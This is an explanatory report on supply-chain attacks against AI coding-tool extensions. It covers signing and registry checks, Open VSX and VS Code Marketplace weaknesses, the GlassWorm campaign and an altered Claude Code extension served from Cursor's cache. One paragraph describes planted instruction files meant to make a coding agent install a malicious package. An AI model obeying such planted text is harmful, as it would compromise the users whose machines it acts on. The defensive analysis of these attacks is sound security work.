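# How tampered releases of AI tools get past build and marketplace checks

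## The steps between source code and the user's machine

AI coding assistants are programs that write, edit and run code for software developers. Many reach developers as extensions, which are add-ons for a code editor such as Microsoft's Visual Studio Code or its derivative Cursor. Others arrive as packages, which are bundles of code that other programs load, and the assistants themselves rely on packages that outsiders wrote. Whether the assistant is an extension or a package, the user receives a finished file, called the artifact, and rarely looks at its source code. Several automated systems operate between the source code and the artifact the user receives.

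A software supply-chain attack changes a program somewhere on the route from source code to the user's machine, so that users install the attacker's version under the product's real name. Between 2024 and 2026, attackers did this to Ultralytics, a computer-vision library; LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to language models; the assistants Amazon Q Developer and Cline; and the copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension served by Cursor's marketplace. The attackers got in at different points. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for protecting the route, lists nine such points, from a malicious producer to a customer who leaves a default password unchanged.

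### From source to artifact

The makers of an imaginary AI coding extension are about to release version 2.4.0. The extension's source code sits in a repository, a store that records every change, or commit. Anyone with write access can add a commit, as can the repository's administrators or an intruder on the server that hosts it. According to SLSA, for example, an attacker took over the PHP programming language's self-hosted source server and inserted two malicious commits.

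A second person should read each commit before it becomes part of a release, but whether this happens depends on whether the repository enforces the rule. At SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, a contractor with repository access pushed a commit that redirected funds to the contractor, and SLSA lists the case as one that two-person review could have caught. Reviewers read the changed lines but rarely the outside packages those lines pull in. After approval, the next system typically checks only that the commit is on the right branch and passes the automated tests. Those tests check whether features work, so malicious code that doesn't break them gets through.

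That next system is the build pipeline, also known as CI/CD. According to the security company BoostSecurity, the pipeline usually pulls the source from the repository, builds it, tests it and uploads the result. For the imaginary extension, building means downloading the packages it depends on, translating and compressing the code, and packing everything into one installable file. At this stage, people can alter the release without touching the reviewed source if they can edit the build instructions, publish a package or tool that the build downloads, or control the build machine.

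Adding code during the build is called build-time injection. The standard example is SolarWinds, whose network-management product Orion was found in 2020 to contain a backdoor. The attacker had compromised the company's build platform and installed an implant that, according to SLSA's summary, injected malicious behaviour during each build. Customers received the backdoored software as an ordinary update with SolarWinds' valid signature.

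Cruder methods also work. The attacker behind The Great Suspender, a browser extension, published software that was not built from its stated source. The event-stream attacker controlled a harmless dependency and released a malicious version of it with no matching change in its source code. The step after the build receives a finished file and has nothing to compare it against unless someone has arranged to send extra evidence with it.

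### Hashes and signatures

The extra evidence nearly always rests on a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called the digest. The widely used SHA-256 produces a 256-bit digest, usually written as 64 characters. The same input gives the same digest on every machine. For the five bytes of the word "hello", the digest begins 2cf24dba and ends 938b9824. Adding an exclamation mark, a change of one byte, produces a digest that begins ce06092f and ends ec3a308b, as the tutorial *SHA-256 Hashing Explained* shows. Replacing a letter has the same effect. A reader can't tell from the new digest how small the edit was. In an example on Computer Science Wiki, which uses the shorter function SHA-224, adding a full stop to the end of a sentence changes 111 of the 224 bits, about as many as would change if each bit were chosen at random.

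Some different files must share a digest, because there are more possible files than digests. But nobody has a practical way to find such a pair for SHA-256, so an attacker cannot adjust an altered extension until its digest matches the genuine one's. A user can therefore download a file from an untrusted server and still check that it is genuine. Aalto University's *Extra*, a set of course notes on hash functions, describes computing the download's digest and comparing it with one from a reliable source. This check fails if the file and its digest are on the same web page and an attacker controls that page, because the attacker can replace both.

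A digital signature deals with this weakness. The signer holds two linked keys, a private one that stays secret and a public one that anybody may have. Signing software hashes the artifact and applies the private key to the digest. Aalto University notes that hashing first reduces the amount of data the more demanding private-key step has to process. The user's editor then hashes the file it received and uses the public key to check whether the signature matches.

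Suppose the extension's makers sign "hello" and an attacker later changes it to "hello!". The editor computes a digest beginning ce06092f, but the signature matches only the digest beginning 2cf24dba, so the installation stops. If the attacker instead adds the exclamation mark before signing, the makers' own system signs the altered file, and every later check of that signature succeeds. SolarWinds' customers were in this position, as are the users of any product whose private key an attacker has stolen or whose signing system accepts files from an attacker.

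### From the registry to the editor

Version 2.4.0 now goes to a registry, a service that stores and serves packages; a marketplace is a registry for editor extensions. The registry requires proof that the upload comes from the project, traditionally a publishing token, which is a secret string that lets anyone who has it upload a new version under the project's name. The pipeline needs the token for every release, so its settings usually contain a copy, and there may be another on a maintainer's laptop. A thief who copies the token can upload a version directly, bypassing the repository, the reviewers and the build.

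According to SLSA, an attacker used leaked credentials to attack Codecov, a company whose tool measures how much of a program its tests cover. The attacker placed a malicious artifact in the storage from which users downloaded directly. A newer arrangement, trusted publishing, removes the stored token. The registry instead accepts uploads from a named build workflow that proves its identity with a short-lived credential.

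A registry typically checks that the uploader's credential is valid for the project and that the file is well formed, and it may scan for known malware. It does not normally compare the file with the source code. A working draft of SLSA describes a stricter registry that stores expectations for each package and checks every upload against them before publishing it. The program that installs the package then repeats the check. Some marketplaces also sign packages themselves so that the code editor can detect changes made after the upload.

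Mirrors and caches are servers that copy files from the registry to share its load. Companies also run their own, and Visual Studio Code's *Manage extensions in enterprise environments* explains how to download public extensions and serve them from internal machines. Anyone who operates such a server, or has stolen access to it, can replace the files it serves. According to SLSA, one researcher ran mirrors for several popular registries and could have served malicious packages through them.

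Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* states that in October 2026 an attacker put altered copies of the Claude Code extension directly on the cache behind Cursor's marketplace, and that the copies were never on Open VSX, the registry from which the marketplace draws its extensions. A signature made before the file reaches the cache can expose such a swap if the editor checks it with a public key from a source the attacker does not control. Matching an extension's name does not replace this check. When a company lets its staff install local extension files from an approved list, Visual Studio Code compares the list with the identifiers that each file declares for itself, and its documentation warns that this does not verify where the file came from.

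The last step is the automatic update. According to Visual Studio Code's *Extension Marketplace*, the editor by default checks for new versions of extensions, installs them without asking, and verifies the marketplace's signature during installation unless the user has turned that check off. It also waits 12 hours after a new version is published before installing it, though the user can skip the wait by clicking Update. Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code 1.123 Adds Agent Session Sync, 1M Context Windows* (2026) reported that the delay was introduced in June 2026 at two hours, with an exemption for extensions from trusted publishers such as Microsoft, GitHub and OpenAI. Editors based on Visual Studio Code do not automatically get the same protection. In *Adding VS Code extensions.autoUpdateDelay (minimumReleaseAge)*, a user on Cursor's forum asks the company to adopt the setting.

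The user makes one decision, at the first installation from an outside publisher, when the editor shows a dialog asking whether they trust that publisher, as Visual Studio Code's *Extension runtime security* explains. The answer applies to the publisher rather than to a particular version, so someone who clicked "yes" a year ago receives version 2.4.0 without being asked again. It is quite possible that no person has looked at the release since the reviewer approved the source.

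### Four questions about a release

People call a release "verified" when it has passed any one of these checks, but the checks answer different questions.

A digest or signature can show whether a file's bytes have changed, but only since that digest or signature was computed. A registry signature covers only the path from the marketplace to the editor, so a file altered in the build pipeline still gets a valid signature from the marketplace.

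The registry can record which account or token it accepted for an upload. But a thief can use a stolen token just as the maintainer would, so the publisher's name beside a release identifies the account's owner, who may not have uploaded it.

A release can come from its genuine uploader, arrive intact, and still contain code that isn't in the source repository. In SLSA, build integrity means that a package is built from the correct, unmodified source and dependencies, and that nothing alters it between stages. One kind of evidence for this is a provenance attestation, a signed statement of the source revision and build workflow. Another is a reproducible build, which lets outsiders repeat the build and compare digests. Either helps only if someone checks it against the right source. An earlier version of SLSA gives the example of an attacker who runs the expected build process on an unofficial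 copy of the code. The attestation accurately names the unofficial repository, so a user who checks only that an attestation exists will install the attacker's version.

No signature or build record can show that source code is harmless. SLSA explicitly does not cover whether programmers followed secure coding practices, or organisations that set out to produce malicious software. SpySheriff, a supposed anti-spyware program that was itself malicious, could have reached its users unaltered, from its real publisher, and built from exactly the source its makers intended. Somebody has to examine the code, and can still miss things. The other checks give some assurance that the code being examined is the code that users run.

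### Why AI coding tools make valuable targets

An extension in Visual Studio Code has the same permissions as the editor. It can read and write the user's files, make network requests and start other programs, according to Visual Studio Code. An add-on that highlights to-do notes has the same permissions as an AI assistant extension, so permissions alone do not explain why attackers target AI tools.

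Developers' computers hold source code, passwords and the keys to company systems, and GitLab's *Security considerations for editor extensions* warns that exposed credentials can give access to other systems and services. Those credentials may include publishing tokens for other software, which an attacker could use to release tampered versions of that software too. Restrictions on the AI agent, the part of the tool that carries out tasks by itself, protect the machine only partly. Visual Studio Code's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* cautions that its sandbox, which limits the files and networks a command can reach, covers supported processes and not every tool, and that developer-tool directories and credentials can extend access beyond the project folder. The sandbox gives even less protection against an altered extension, because the extension's own code runs with the editor's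 permissions.

These tools also change quickly. Visual Studio Code has a new release every week, according to its *Manage updates in enterprise environments*, and the altered copies of Claude Code were numbered 2.1.312 and 2.1.313, which suggests a long run of small releases. In the Texas Instruments support forum post *CCSTUDIO-THEIA*, a customer asks for automatic updates because the extension is updated so often. This is one customer's request, but it makes sense because people want the latest models. Frequent releases also give users little reason to be surprised by another new version.

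Unlike other extensions, AI tools can act on written instructions. An attacker who alters a release may therefore not need a conventional malicious program. A passage of ordinary English in a file that the agent reads might be enough, and a scanner that looks for known malware is unlikely to detect it. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026), a news digest, reports that the security company Forever Security found such text outside any release, in an instruction file in a Downloads folder. The file was meant to make Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, install a malicious package. Similar text in an official update would reach every user who had automatic updates switched on, and the agent would act on it with whatever permissions each user had already granted.

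## What the VS Code Marketplace and Open VSX check

Visual Studio Code (VS Code) installs extensions from Microsoft's Visual Studio Marketplace. Editors that other companies built from VS Code's source code, such as Cursor and Windsurf, rely on Open VSX, a registry that belongs to the non-profit Eclipse Foundation. Both marketplaces scan and sign the extensions that publishers upload, but "verified" means something different on each. Open VSX did not scan uploads before release until 2026, after attackers had used it to spread malware.

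### Why other editors use Open VSX

Microsoft's terms of use let only Microsoft's own products download from its marketplace, according to Koi Security, a company that searches for malicious extensions. Anyone may build an editor from VS Code's open-source code, but that editor must get its extensions elsewhere. Open VSX has supplied them since 2020. These editors also can't use some of Microsoft's own extensions. The Eclipse Foundation notes that Microsoft's C and C++ tools stopped working in Cursor and similar editors in 2025 because of licensing and distribution enforcement.

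AI editors have made Open VSX much busier. In *Open VSX Registry surpasses 300 million monthly downloads*, Loungou (2026) reported more than 10,000 extensions from over 6,500 publishers and listed Amazon's Kiro, Google's Antigravity, Cursor and Windsurf among the editors that use the registry.

Both marketplaces identify an extension by a publisher name and an extension name joined by a full stop, but they keep separate accounts. A developer who publishes under a name on Microsoft's marketplace has no automatic right to that name on Open VSX, where somebody else may register it first.

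### Accounts, names and the "verified" mark

On Microsoft's marketplace, a developer creates a publisher account and decides who may upload under it. Microsoft automatically rejects names that people could easily mistake for a popular publisher's. Lookalikes are an old problem there. TechRadar's *The VSCode Marketplace is pretty easy to hack with malicious extensions* reports that AquaSec researchers tried uploading an imitation of an extension with 27 million downloads and concluded that the marketplace was very easy to abuse.

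To get a blue check mark beside its name, a publisher must prove that it owns a web domain, and both the publisher and the domain must have been in good standing for at least six months. The waiting period is fairly new. In June 2024, *VS Code Marketplace Flaw Let Attackers Include Malicious Extensions* in Cyber Security News reported researchers' finding that a domain costing about $5 was enough. Even under the easier requirement, only about 1,800 of some 45,000 publishers were verified, according to an open letter to Microsoft from researchers whose work Koi Security hosts.

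The six-month rule makes it slower to set up a throwaway account with a check mark. It does not stop an attacker from taking over an account that already has one, and Microsoft does not base the mark on the quality or safety of the publisher's code.

Open VSX uses "verified" differently. The publisher part of an extension's identifier is called a namespace. Open VSX's *Namespace Access* explains that a user who creates a namespace becomes a contributor, who can upload to it, but not its owner. To become the owner, the user opens a public request on GitHub, where anyone can object. Open VSX marks a version as verified if its namespace has an owner and the account that uploaded it is a member of the namespace. It still publishes versions that fail this test, but shows a warning icon on their web pages.

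The Open VSX mark is therefore about a particular upload, while Microsoft's is about a publisher's domain and record. Users can't tell from either mark whether publishers with the same name on the two marketplaces are the same people.

Until recently, publishers at both marketplaces proved their right to upload with a stored token. Microsoft has begun to offer trusted publishing, in which the marketplace compares the identity of the build workflow with a policy the publisher has set. *Moving Visual Studio Extension Publishing to OIDC* (Kristensen, 2026) describes the change for two extensions to Visual Studio, Microsoft's older programming environment, which shares the marketplace with VS Code. In October 2026, Mikaël Barbero, the Eclipse Foundation's head of security, argued for trusted publishing on Open VSX in a post on the foundation's blog.

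### Scanning and removal

Microsoft scans every new extension and every update with several antivirus engines, and publishes it only once the scan is clean. It also runs the extension in an isolated virtual machine to see what it does. The antivirus engines may not recognise new malware on the day it is uploaded, so Microsoft scans each package again shortly after publication and periodically rescans the entire marketplace, according to *Security and Trust in Visual Studio Marketplace* by Sean (2025), a Microsoft product manager. Security engineers examine anything flagged by the later scans or the virtual machine before removing it.

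A separate scan checks each extension for secrets, such as passwords and access tokens, that developers have included by mistake. If the scan finds any, the marketplace blocks the upload. This protects publishers as well as users, since the secret may be a publishing token.

When Microsoft confirms that an extension is malicious, it removes it from the Marketplace and adds it to a block list. Visual Studio Code then automatically uninstalls existing copies. This stops the extension from running again but can't recover passwords it has already sent away. Sean reports that Microsoft reviewed 136 extensions for malicious code between January and June 2025 and removed 110 of them. That is a high rate of correct suspicions, but it is little help in estimating how much malware the scans miss, because nobody reviews an extension unless a scan or a user has flagged it.

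Until 2026, Open VSX, unlike the VS Code Marketplace, published extensions first and investigated when somebody complained. In January 2026, the Eclipse Foundation's *Strengthening supply-chain security in Open VSX* acknowledged that this could not keep up with the number of uploads, and set out a plan to check extensions before publication. Staff would monitor the results in February without blocking anything, adjust the checks to reduce false alarms, and begin enforcing them in March.

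According to Koi Security's description of the new system, the registry saves an uploaded extension but keeps it unavailable for download while checks run. Quick checks come first, and the registry immediately rejects an extension that fails any of them. Slower scanners then run in the background, and the extension becomes available once it passes them all. If a scanner finds a threat, the registry quarantines the extension until an administrator has reviewed it. The quick checks include name comparisons, which heise online's *Bugs without bounty* describes as a way to catch deliberate near-misspellings of popular extensions.

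Koi found a flaw in this system within days of its introduction. The code that started the scanners returned the same result whether the registry's operators had set up no scanners or all the scanners had failed to start. Publishing the extension was reasonable in the first case, but the registry also did so in the second. An attacker with a free account could cause the scanners to fail by uploading so many extensions at once that the registry ran out of database connections. The registry then published the unscanned extensions and recorded them as having passed. The routine that was supposed to retry failed scans had the same flaw.

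Koi reproduced the failure under controlled conditions and reported it on 8 February 2026, and the Open VSX team fixed it on 11 February. The danger then was probably smaller than Koi's account implies, because the Eclipse Foundation had planned not to block anything that month. If the flaw had still been there once enforcement began, publishers and users would have had a false record of a successful scan.

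In April 2026 the Eclipse Foundation started a programme that publicly recognises, but does not pay, researchers who report security problems in Open VSX. Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project that helped pay for the reforms, says administrators can now also revoke a user's tokens at once and monitor download patterns for anything unusual. It reports that the registry now catches malicious uploads before distribution, but doesn't say how many it catches or misses. Later campaigns, discussed below, show that it still misses some.

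### Signatures outside Microsoft's editor

When VS Code installs an extension, it checks a registry signature made by Microsoft. The publisher doesn't sign anything. In June 2025, publisher signing was still just a possibility for future work, starting with Microsoft's own extensions.

The signature covers a manifest that lists every file in the package with its size and SHA-256 digest. Anyone who alters a file after publication must also alter the manifest, and then the signature no longer matches.

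VS Code performs this check with a separate module, *@vscode/vsce-sign*, which is under a Microsoft software licence. So the makers of another editor can't assume that the open-source licence for the rest of VS Code lets them distribute it. Microsoft also releases the module in separate versions for different platforms, which is awkward for projects that support other platforms.

The module *node-ovsx-sign* is an alternative that produces and checks manifests in a compatible format and contains no compiled, platform-specific code. Here too, the registry holds the private key, so an Open VSX signature shows that the file is the one Open VSX accepted, but not that it matches the extension of the same name on Microsoft's marketplace.

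An editor's developers still have to connect the alternative module to their own program, and some had trouble doing so. Users of Arch Linux, a Linux operating system, reported in Arch Linux's *Code cannot verify the extension signature* that verification failed from VS Code version 1.100 onwards, whichever marketplace they used. In May 2025, a maintainer of code-server, which runs VS Code in a web browser, wrote in a discussion opened by sourishkrout that the project might have to turn verification off in its next release. The maintainer believed that VSCodium, another editor derived from VS Code, already did so. However, the people who prepare VS Code for the FreeBSD operating system have added the Open VSX module.

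An editor derived from VS Code may not detect an altered file, such as the copies of Claude Code in Cursor's cache, even though Open VSX signs its extensions.

### The nightly job that could publish anything

Many authors never upload their extensions to Open VSX, so the registry's operators kept a public list of extensions that an automatic job would build and publish on the authors' behalf. The job used an account, @open-vsx, that could publish into any namespace. In May 2025 Koi Security discovered that the extensions on the list could steal this account's token. The flaw later received the identifier CVE-2025-6705.

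According to Koi, the job went through the list every night. It copied each extension's source code from the author's repository and checked the version number. If it was higher than the published version's, the job ran npm install, which downloads the packages a program depends on. Then it built the extension and uploaded it with the @open-vsx token.

The weakness was that the job installed npm packages in an environment that contained the token. Packages may include scripts that npm runs automatically during installation, so a script could read the token and send it elsewhere before anyone had installed the finished extension. Koi confirmed this with a test repository.

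The Eclipse Foundation's *Eclipse Open VSX Registry Security Advisory* describes two ways to exploit the flaw. An attacker could take over an extension already on the list, perhaps by breaking into its developer's account. Or the attacker could submit a harmless extension, wait for a person to approve its addition to the list, and put the malicious script in a later version. Nobody repeated the approval when an extension's code changed. Koi's account implies that controlling a package that an extension depended on might also have been enough, because the job ran those packages' scripts too.

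Koi called the result a "full marketplace takeover" that put more than ten million developers at risk, and said that someone who stole the token could overwrite existing extensions. The Eclipse Foundation disagreed, saying that the token allowed new versions under any name but could not overwrite or delete published versions or reach the registry's administrative functions.

This difference would have mattered little to most users. An attacker who could not replace version 2.4.0 could have published a malicious 2.4.1, and editors with automatic updates would have installed it. The limits would have helped mainly users who had pinned an older version, and made it easier for everyone else to go back to one. Open VSX's web page would have shown a warning if @open-vsx published into someone else's namespace, but users whose editors update in the background have no reason to visit that page.

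Koi reported the flaw on 4 May 2025 and had reviewed six proposed fixes by 22 May. According to the Eclipse Foundation, the final fix, which isolates each build and keeps credentials away from it, went live on 24 June. The operators then replaced the old token, which may have been exposed and had remained valid for more than seven weeks after the report.

The Eclipse Foundation then checked whether anyone had used the flaw. Every upload made with the stolen token would have appeared under the privileged account, so staff could start from a complete list of that account's uploads. They found 14 extensions (20 versions) that had no clear link to the automatic list. Operators had probably published these by hand. Another 51 extensions (61 versions) were on the list but looked irregular, for instance because the source repository had no matching release. Staff also looked for differences between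 the Open VSX and Microsoft copies, and for sudden changes of publisher. They found no evidence of compromise in any of the 81 versions, but deactivated them all as a precaution while they contacted the authors.

A registry can reasonably build extensions from source on its own machines. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) explains that the Linux distributions Debian and Fedora build packages this way, from source uploaded by a vetted group. Users then have some assurance about where the finished file came from, which they don't get from a file built on an unknown developer's laptop. Open VSX's mistake was to let the code being built read a token that worked for every name in the registry. The Eclipse Foundation's advisory recommends separate credentials for each namespace, so that a similar theft would endanger only one, and suggests that the operators consider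 shutting down automatic publishing.

### Names that nobody had claimed

An attacker can publish under a trusted name without a powerful token if the name is unclaimed. Koi Security's *A single inherited config file put millions of developers at risk* describes the company's test of this in late 2025. VS Code recommends extensions to its users. For example, it suggests a PostgreSQL extension to someone who has the PostgreSQL database program on their computer. Cursor, Windsurf, Antigravity and other editors had copied Microsoft's list of recommendations along with the rest of the code. Some of the listed extensions existed only on Microsoft's marketplace, and anyone could claim their names on Open VSX.

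Koi registered six of these names and uploaded extensions that did nothing. They had no icons, and their descriptions said they were placeholders. More than 500 people installed the PostgreSQL one, and the six together were installed over 1,000 times. Koi attributes the installations to the editors' recommendations, which is plausible because an empty extension has little else to attract people. However, the test had no comparison group, and its results don't distinguish people who followed a recommendation from those who searched for the name.

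Cursor fixed the problem by 1 December 2025. Google closed the report twice without fixing anything, then accepted it on 26 November after Koi explained again that the attacker needed only an ordinary account. It removed 13 recommendations in December and marked the matter as fixed on 1 January 2026. Windsurf never replied. The Eclipse Foundation checked the other names on the editors' lists and removed contributors who had no official connection to them.

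In July 2026, Pluto Security, another security company, showed that removing bad recommendations had not solved the larger problem. Editors such as Cursor offer to import a new user's extensions from VS Code. The editors that Pluto tested read only the extensions' names and downloaded whatever Open VSX offered under those names, instead of copying the files already on the computer.

Pluto's researchers chose an extension with more than 115,000 installations on Microsoft's marketplace that its author had never published on Open VSX. They claimed its name on Open VSX and uploaded a harmless stand-in with none of the original code. When they imported the original from VS Code into Cursor, Cursor installed the stand-in without a warning. They then published a second version of the stand-in, wiped the test machine and repeated the import, and Cursor installed the newer version.

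The researchers also compared what different editors show the user when an extension comes from an unverified uploader. This is one of the more direct tests of the Open VSX "verified" mark. The registry's website showed a clear warning that named the uploader's account. The AI editors Cursor, Windsurf and Devin showed a warning when the user installed the extension by hand, but not during an import. Kiro showed one in both cases. All four editors' warnings prompted the user to decide whether to trust the publisher, but displayed the name the uploader had claimed instead of the uploader's actual account, so the user was in effect deciding whether to trust the original author.

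Pluto's stand-in recorded 288 downloads in six days. Pluto treats each as a copy on somebody's machine, but automated downloads can inflate these counts. The same investigation found a counterfeit with 1.5 million recorded downloads after 16 days, more than the 962,000 installations the genuine extension had gained on Microsoft's marketplace over years. Inflated counts help attackers because users often take a high count as evidence that an extension is safe.

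That counterfeit was one of 150 that Pluto found on Open VSX. They used the names of extensions with over 46 million combined installations on Microsoft's marketplace, and nearly every one came from its own recently created GitHub account. None contained malicious code when Pluto examined them, but many started whenever the editor opened, while the originals waited until the user needed them. Pluto interprets this as preparation for adding malicious code in a later update. That fits the pattern well, but Pluto reported the extensions before any such update appeared, and Open VSX removed them.

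The registry's new name checks had been in place for months by then, if the Eclipse Foundation kept to its timetable. But a check for near-misspellings would not necessarily have helped, because the attackers used the exact names, and comparing those with other extensions on Open VSX finds nothing when the genuine author has never published there.

An editor can give users a better warning. In a code change for Amazon Web Services, the developer azmkercso made the editor query Open VSX directly to check whether each namespace has a verified owner. If a namespace is unverified, the editor's dialog adds a note that anyone can claim such a namespace and that the extension may not come from the person the user expects.

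Counterfeit extensions kept appearing in the meantime. In August 2026, *Fake Open VSX Extensions Harvest Private Repo and CI Data* (Mascellino, 2026) reported on 77 that contacted the same internet domain, 19 of which collected information about users' code repositories and build systems. Cleaning up can also affect the genuine publishers, because the registry lists malicious extensions by name. Later that month, the registry took three names off the list as the impersonated publishers moved to claim them, according to *Open VSX Unblocks Extension IDs Used in Malware Campaign* (Gooding, 2026).

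### GlassWorm and uploads with valid credentials

The GlassWorm campaign began in October 2025 and used real publishers' accounts. Koi Security, which discovered and named it, listed 15 malicious versions of 13 extensions on Open VSX, and one extension on Microsoft's marketplace whose name resembled that of the AI assistant Cline. The attackers hid part of their code in Unicode characters that editors don't display, so a person reading the file would see blank space. Once installed, the malware looked for cryptocurrency wallets and for credentials to GitHub, Open VSX and npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. It could also give the attackers remote control of the computer.

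The attackers got some of their access from publishing tokens that developers had accidentally left in public repositories. The security company Wiz had found leaked tokens, and the Eclipse Foundation's *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025) confirmed that the attackers used some of them. They did not break into the registry's own systems. The Eclipse Foundation revoked the tokens, removed the extensions it knew about and declared the incident closed on 21 October.

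Koi and the Eclipse Foundation disagreed about how bad the attack had been. Koi described the malware as a worm, a program that spreads by itself, which stole one developer's credentials and used them to infect more extensions. The Eclipse Foundation replied that the stolen credentials could extend the attackers' reach, but that the malware did not spread by itself. Koi's own page offers some support for this, because its list of what was then happening on infected machines described the checking of stolen credentials as preparation for spreading. The Eclipse Foundation also thought that the reported 35,800 downloads overstated the number of victims, since bots had inflated the count.

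The disagreement matters for how fast such a campaign could grow, but less for whether the registry could have recognised the uploads, because a valid token looks the same whether a person or a program stole it. The Eclipse Foundation responded by shortening the life of tokens and making them easier to revoke. It also gave them a recognisable prefix so that automated searches can find leaked ones in public code.

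The GlassWorm campaign continued after these measures. On 30 January 2026, attackers pushed updates containing GlassWorm to four established Open VSX extensions from the publisher oorzc. The Hacker News (2026) reported in February that they had compromised the real developer's resources. Some of the extensions were more than two years old, and the four together had over 22,000 downloads before the malicious versions appeared.

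In April, when the new scanning was due to be in force, researchers found 73 copies of legitimate extensions on Open VSX. According to The Hacker News (2026), six were malicious and the rest seemed intended to receive a harmful update later. It put the GlassWorm campaign's total since 21 December 2025 at more than 320 artifacts. GlassWorm also got into the VS Code Marketplace, although Microsoft had been scanning extensions for longer. In October 2026, *Pretty Themes, Hidden Loaders* (Boychenko, 2026) described two malicious colour themes that were linked to the campaign and had thousands of installations across the two marketplaces.

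A careful user can notice signs of a copied extension, such as an unfamiliar account, but the oorzc updates came through the publisher's own access. If a stolen account is a member of a verified namespace, Open VSX marks the thief's upload as verified. On Microsoft's marketplace, a publisher keeps its blue check mark until somebody discovers the theft. The registry also signs the malicious version, and Nesbitt points out that its signature does not distinguish a thief's upload from the project's own.

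That leaves the malware scan as the only one of these checks that might stop the release, and it works only if it recognises the code as harmful. Hidden characters make this harder, as does code that downloads its harmful part after installation. Trusted publishing would remove the need for a stored token that could be stolen, but an attacker who can change the build workflow or its source code can still have the workflow publish the malicious version under its valid identity.

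## Cursor's marketplace and the altered Claude Code extension, October 2026

In October 2026, somebody put altered copies of versions 2.1.312 and 2.1.313 of Anthropic's Claude Code extension on the cache behind Cursor's marketplace. The copies reached users without being uploaded to a registry, a step the attackers behind GlassWorm had needed.

The altered copies were available from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time on 29 October, a little over 11 hours, according to Cursor's *Security notice*, published the same day. Cursor said at most 5,000 users were affected. That figure covers everyone who requested certain cached versions of the extension that day, including any who did so outside those hours.

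### From a supplier's key to the marketplace cache

The attack began at Fireworks AI, a company that trains and runs AI models for business customers. Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a storage area containing coding-agent traces, which are records of what a user and an AI agent did during a programming session. Most of the traces dated from 2025, and all came from users whose settings allowed Cursor to train models on their sessions. In its statement of 13 November, Cursor says that Fireworks exposed the key and that an attacker used it to copy the traces.

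Greig (2026) reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that Fireworks had two breaches that month. The company discovered the first on 6 October, and investigators found that a criminal group had stolen account information and secrets. In the second, attackers broke into a cloud provider on 23 October and used that access the next day to reach Fireworks' development machines. Cursor's account doesn't identify which breach exposed its key, so the attacker may have had the key for more than three weeks before the marketplace attack, or for only five days.

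The key was read-only, so a thief could copy the traces but not change them. A small number of traces contained credentials that nobody had removed. An agent can pick up a password by reading a settings file, and the password then stays in the record of the session. Cursor says that fewer than 0.01% of its customers had credentials in the stolen traces. The attacker used some of the credentials from the traces to get into online services that Cursor relied on. Cursor doesn't say whose sessions those credentials came from, but its own employees' sessions seem the most likely source.

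The attacker took archived source code, customer-support emails, usage data and credentials that customers had sent to the support team from those services. The attacker also took an internal credential that allowed writing to the marketplace's cache. Cursor doesn't say where that credential was stored. The company later added scanning for secrets to all its code repositories, which may suggest the credential was in an archived one, but it also extended the scanning to other internal data.

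Cursor lists its discovery of the intrusion before the attack on the marketplace. If the list is chronological, the company was already revoking and replacing credentials when the attacker used the one for the cache. Cursor says it replaced the exposed credentials it found in order of risk, starting with the highest. A credential that can change what thousands of editors install should be among the first replaced, but Cursor could only prioritize it once it knew that the attacker might have it.

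### How users received a different file from the one on Open VSX

The attacker changed only the copies in the cache and left the originals on Open VSX alone. They didn't need Anthropic's publishing token, because they uploaded nothing under Anthropic's name, and they didn't need to change its source code or build pipeline, because they altered a finished file. Open VSX's scanners could examine only files on Open VSX. A provenance attestation for Anthropic's build, if there had been one, would have accurately described the original. These checks could all have worked correctly while some of Cursor's users received an altered copy.

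The swap affected only some users of the two versions, because the extension comes as a separate file for each type of computer. Cursor's *セキュリティに関するお知らせ*, the Japanese edition of the notice as revised on 30 October, lists altered packages for Windows and for Macs with Apple's own processors. Two people could therefore have installed version 2.1.313 at the same time, one on Linux and one on such a Mac, and only the Mac user would have received the attacker's code.

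In *An 11-hour wait would have stopped the Claude Code extension backdoor*, the technology consultant Heaton (2026) points out that a company's list of approved extensions would not have blocked the altered copies, because they carried Anthropic's real identifier. Heaton recommends approving particular versions of the most sensitive extensions instead. This would have protected a company that had approved only an earlier version, but one that had approved 2.1.312 would still have been exposed if somebody installed it during those 11 hours, because the attacker changed the contents and kept the version number. The company would have had to approve a digest to detect that change.

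Heaton also suggests using the waiting period for new versions, which Cursor offers to teams but leaves off by default. Whether it would have worked here depends on whether the wait starts when a version is first published or when a changed file appears in the cache.

### What the added code did

In *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise*, Hall (2026) analysed the altered extension for Phorion, a company that sells security monitoring for Macs. The attacker had added code to the start of the extension's main file, and the rest looked like the standard extension. The editor ran this code as soon as it loaded the file, before Claude Code itself started, so users didn't have to open or click anything. Claude Code probably kept working normally afterwards, so users would have had little reason to suspect anything.

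The code was meant to give the attacker lasting access to the computer through SSH (Secure Shell), a standard system for logging in to a computer remotely. It added the attacker's key to the computer's list of keys accepted for SSH logins. It then tried to turn on the computer's SSH service and connect to the attacker's server, so that the attacker could log in through that connection. The connection had to start from the victim's computer because firewalls generally block incoming connections from strangers but allow outgoing ones.

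The code also sent the attacker a description of the computer, including the username, the internet address and the email address the developer used for recording code changes. It sent the names of environment variables but not their values. Environment variables are settings that programs read when they run, and they often contain passwords or keys. From the names, an attacker could work out which services a developer had keys for, and so which computers were worth logging in to. Cursor still advised people with affected computers to replace their credentials, because anyone who logged in through the backdoor could have read the values later.

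On most computers the attempt to switch on SSH failed. Switching it on requires administrator rights, which extensions rarely have, and Hall found nothing in the code that could obtain them. The attacker had also made programming mistakes. On a Mac, the code first checked whether SSH was off. Without administrator rights the check returned an error, which the code treated as if SSH were already on. On Windows, the code sent its instructions to a command interpreter that Windows doesn't normally have.

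In its first notice, Cursor said that the login step would fail unless the user had started Cursor with administrator rights, which it called highly unusual. This is too reassuring because, as Hall points out, some Mac users may have turned on remote login themselves, or might do so later. The attacker's key would then work even if the login step had failed. Developers have more reason than most people to use remote login.

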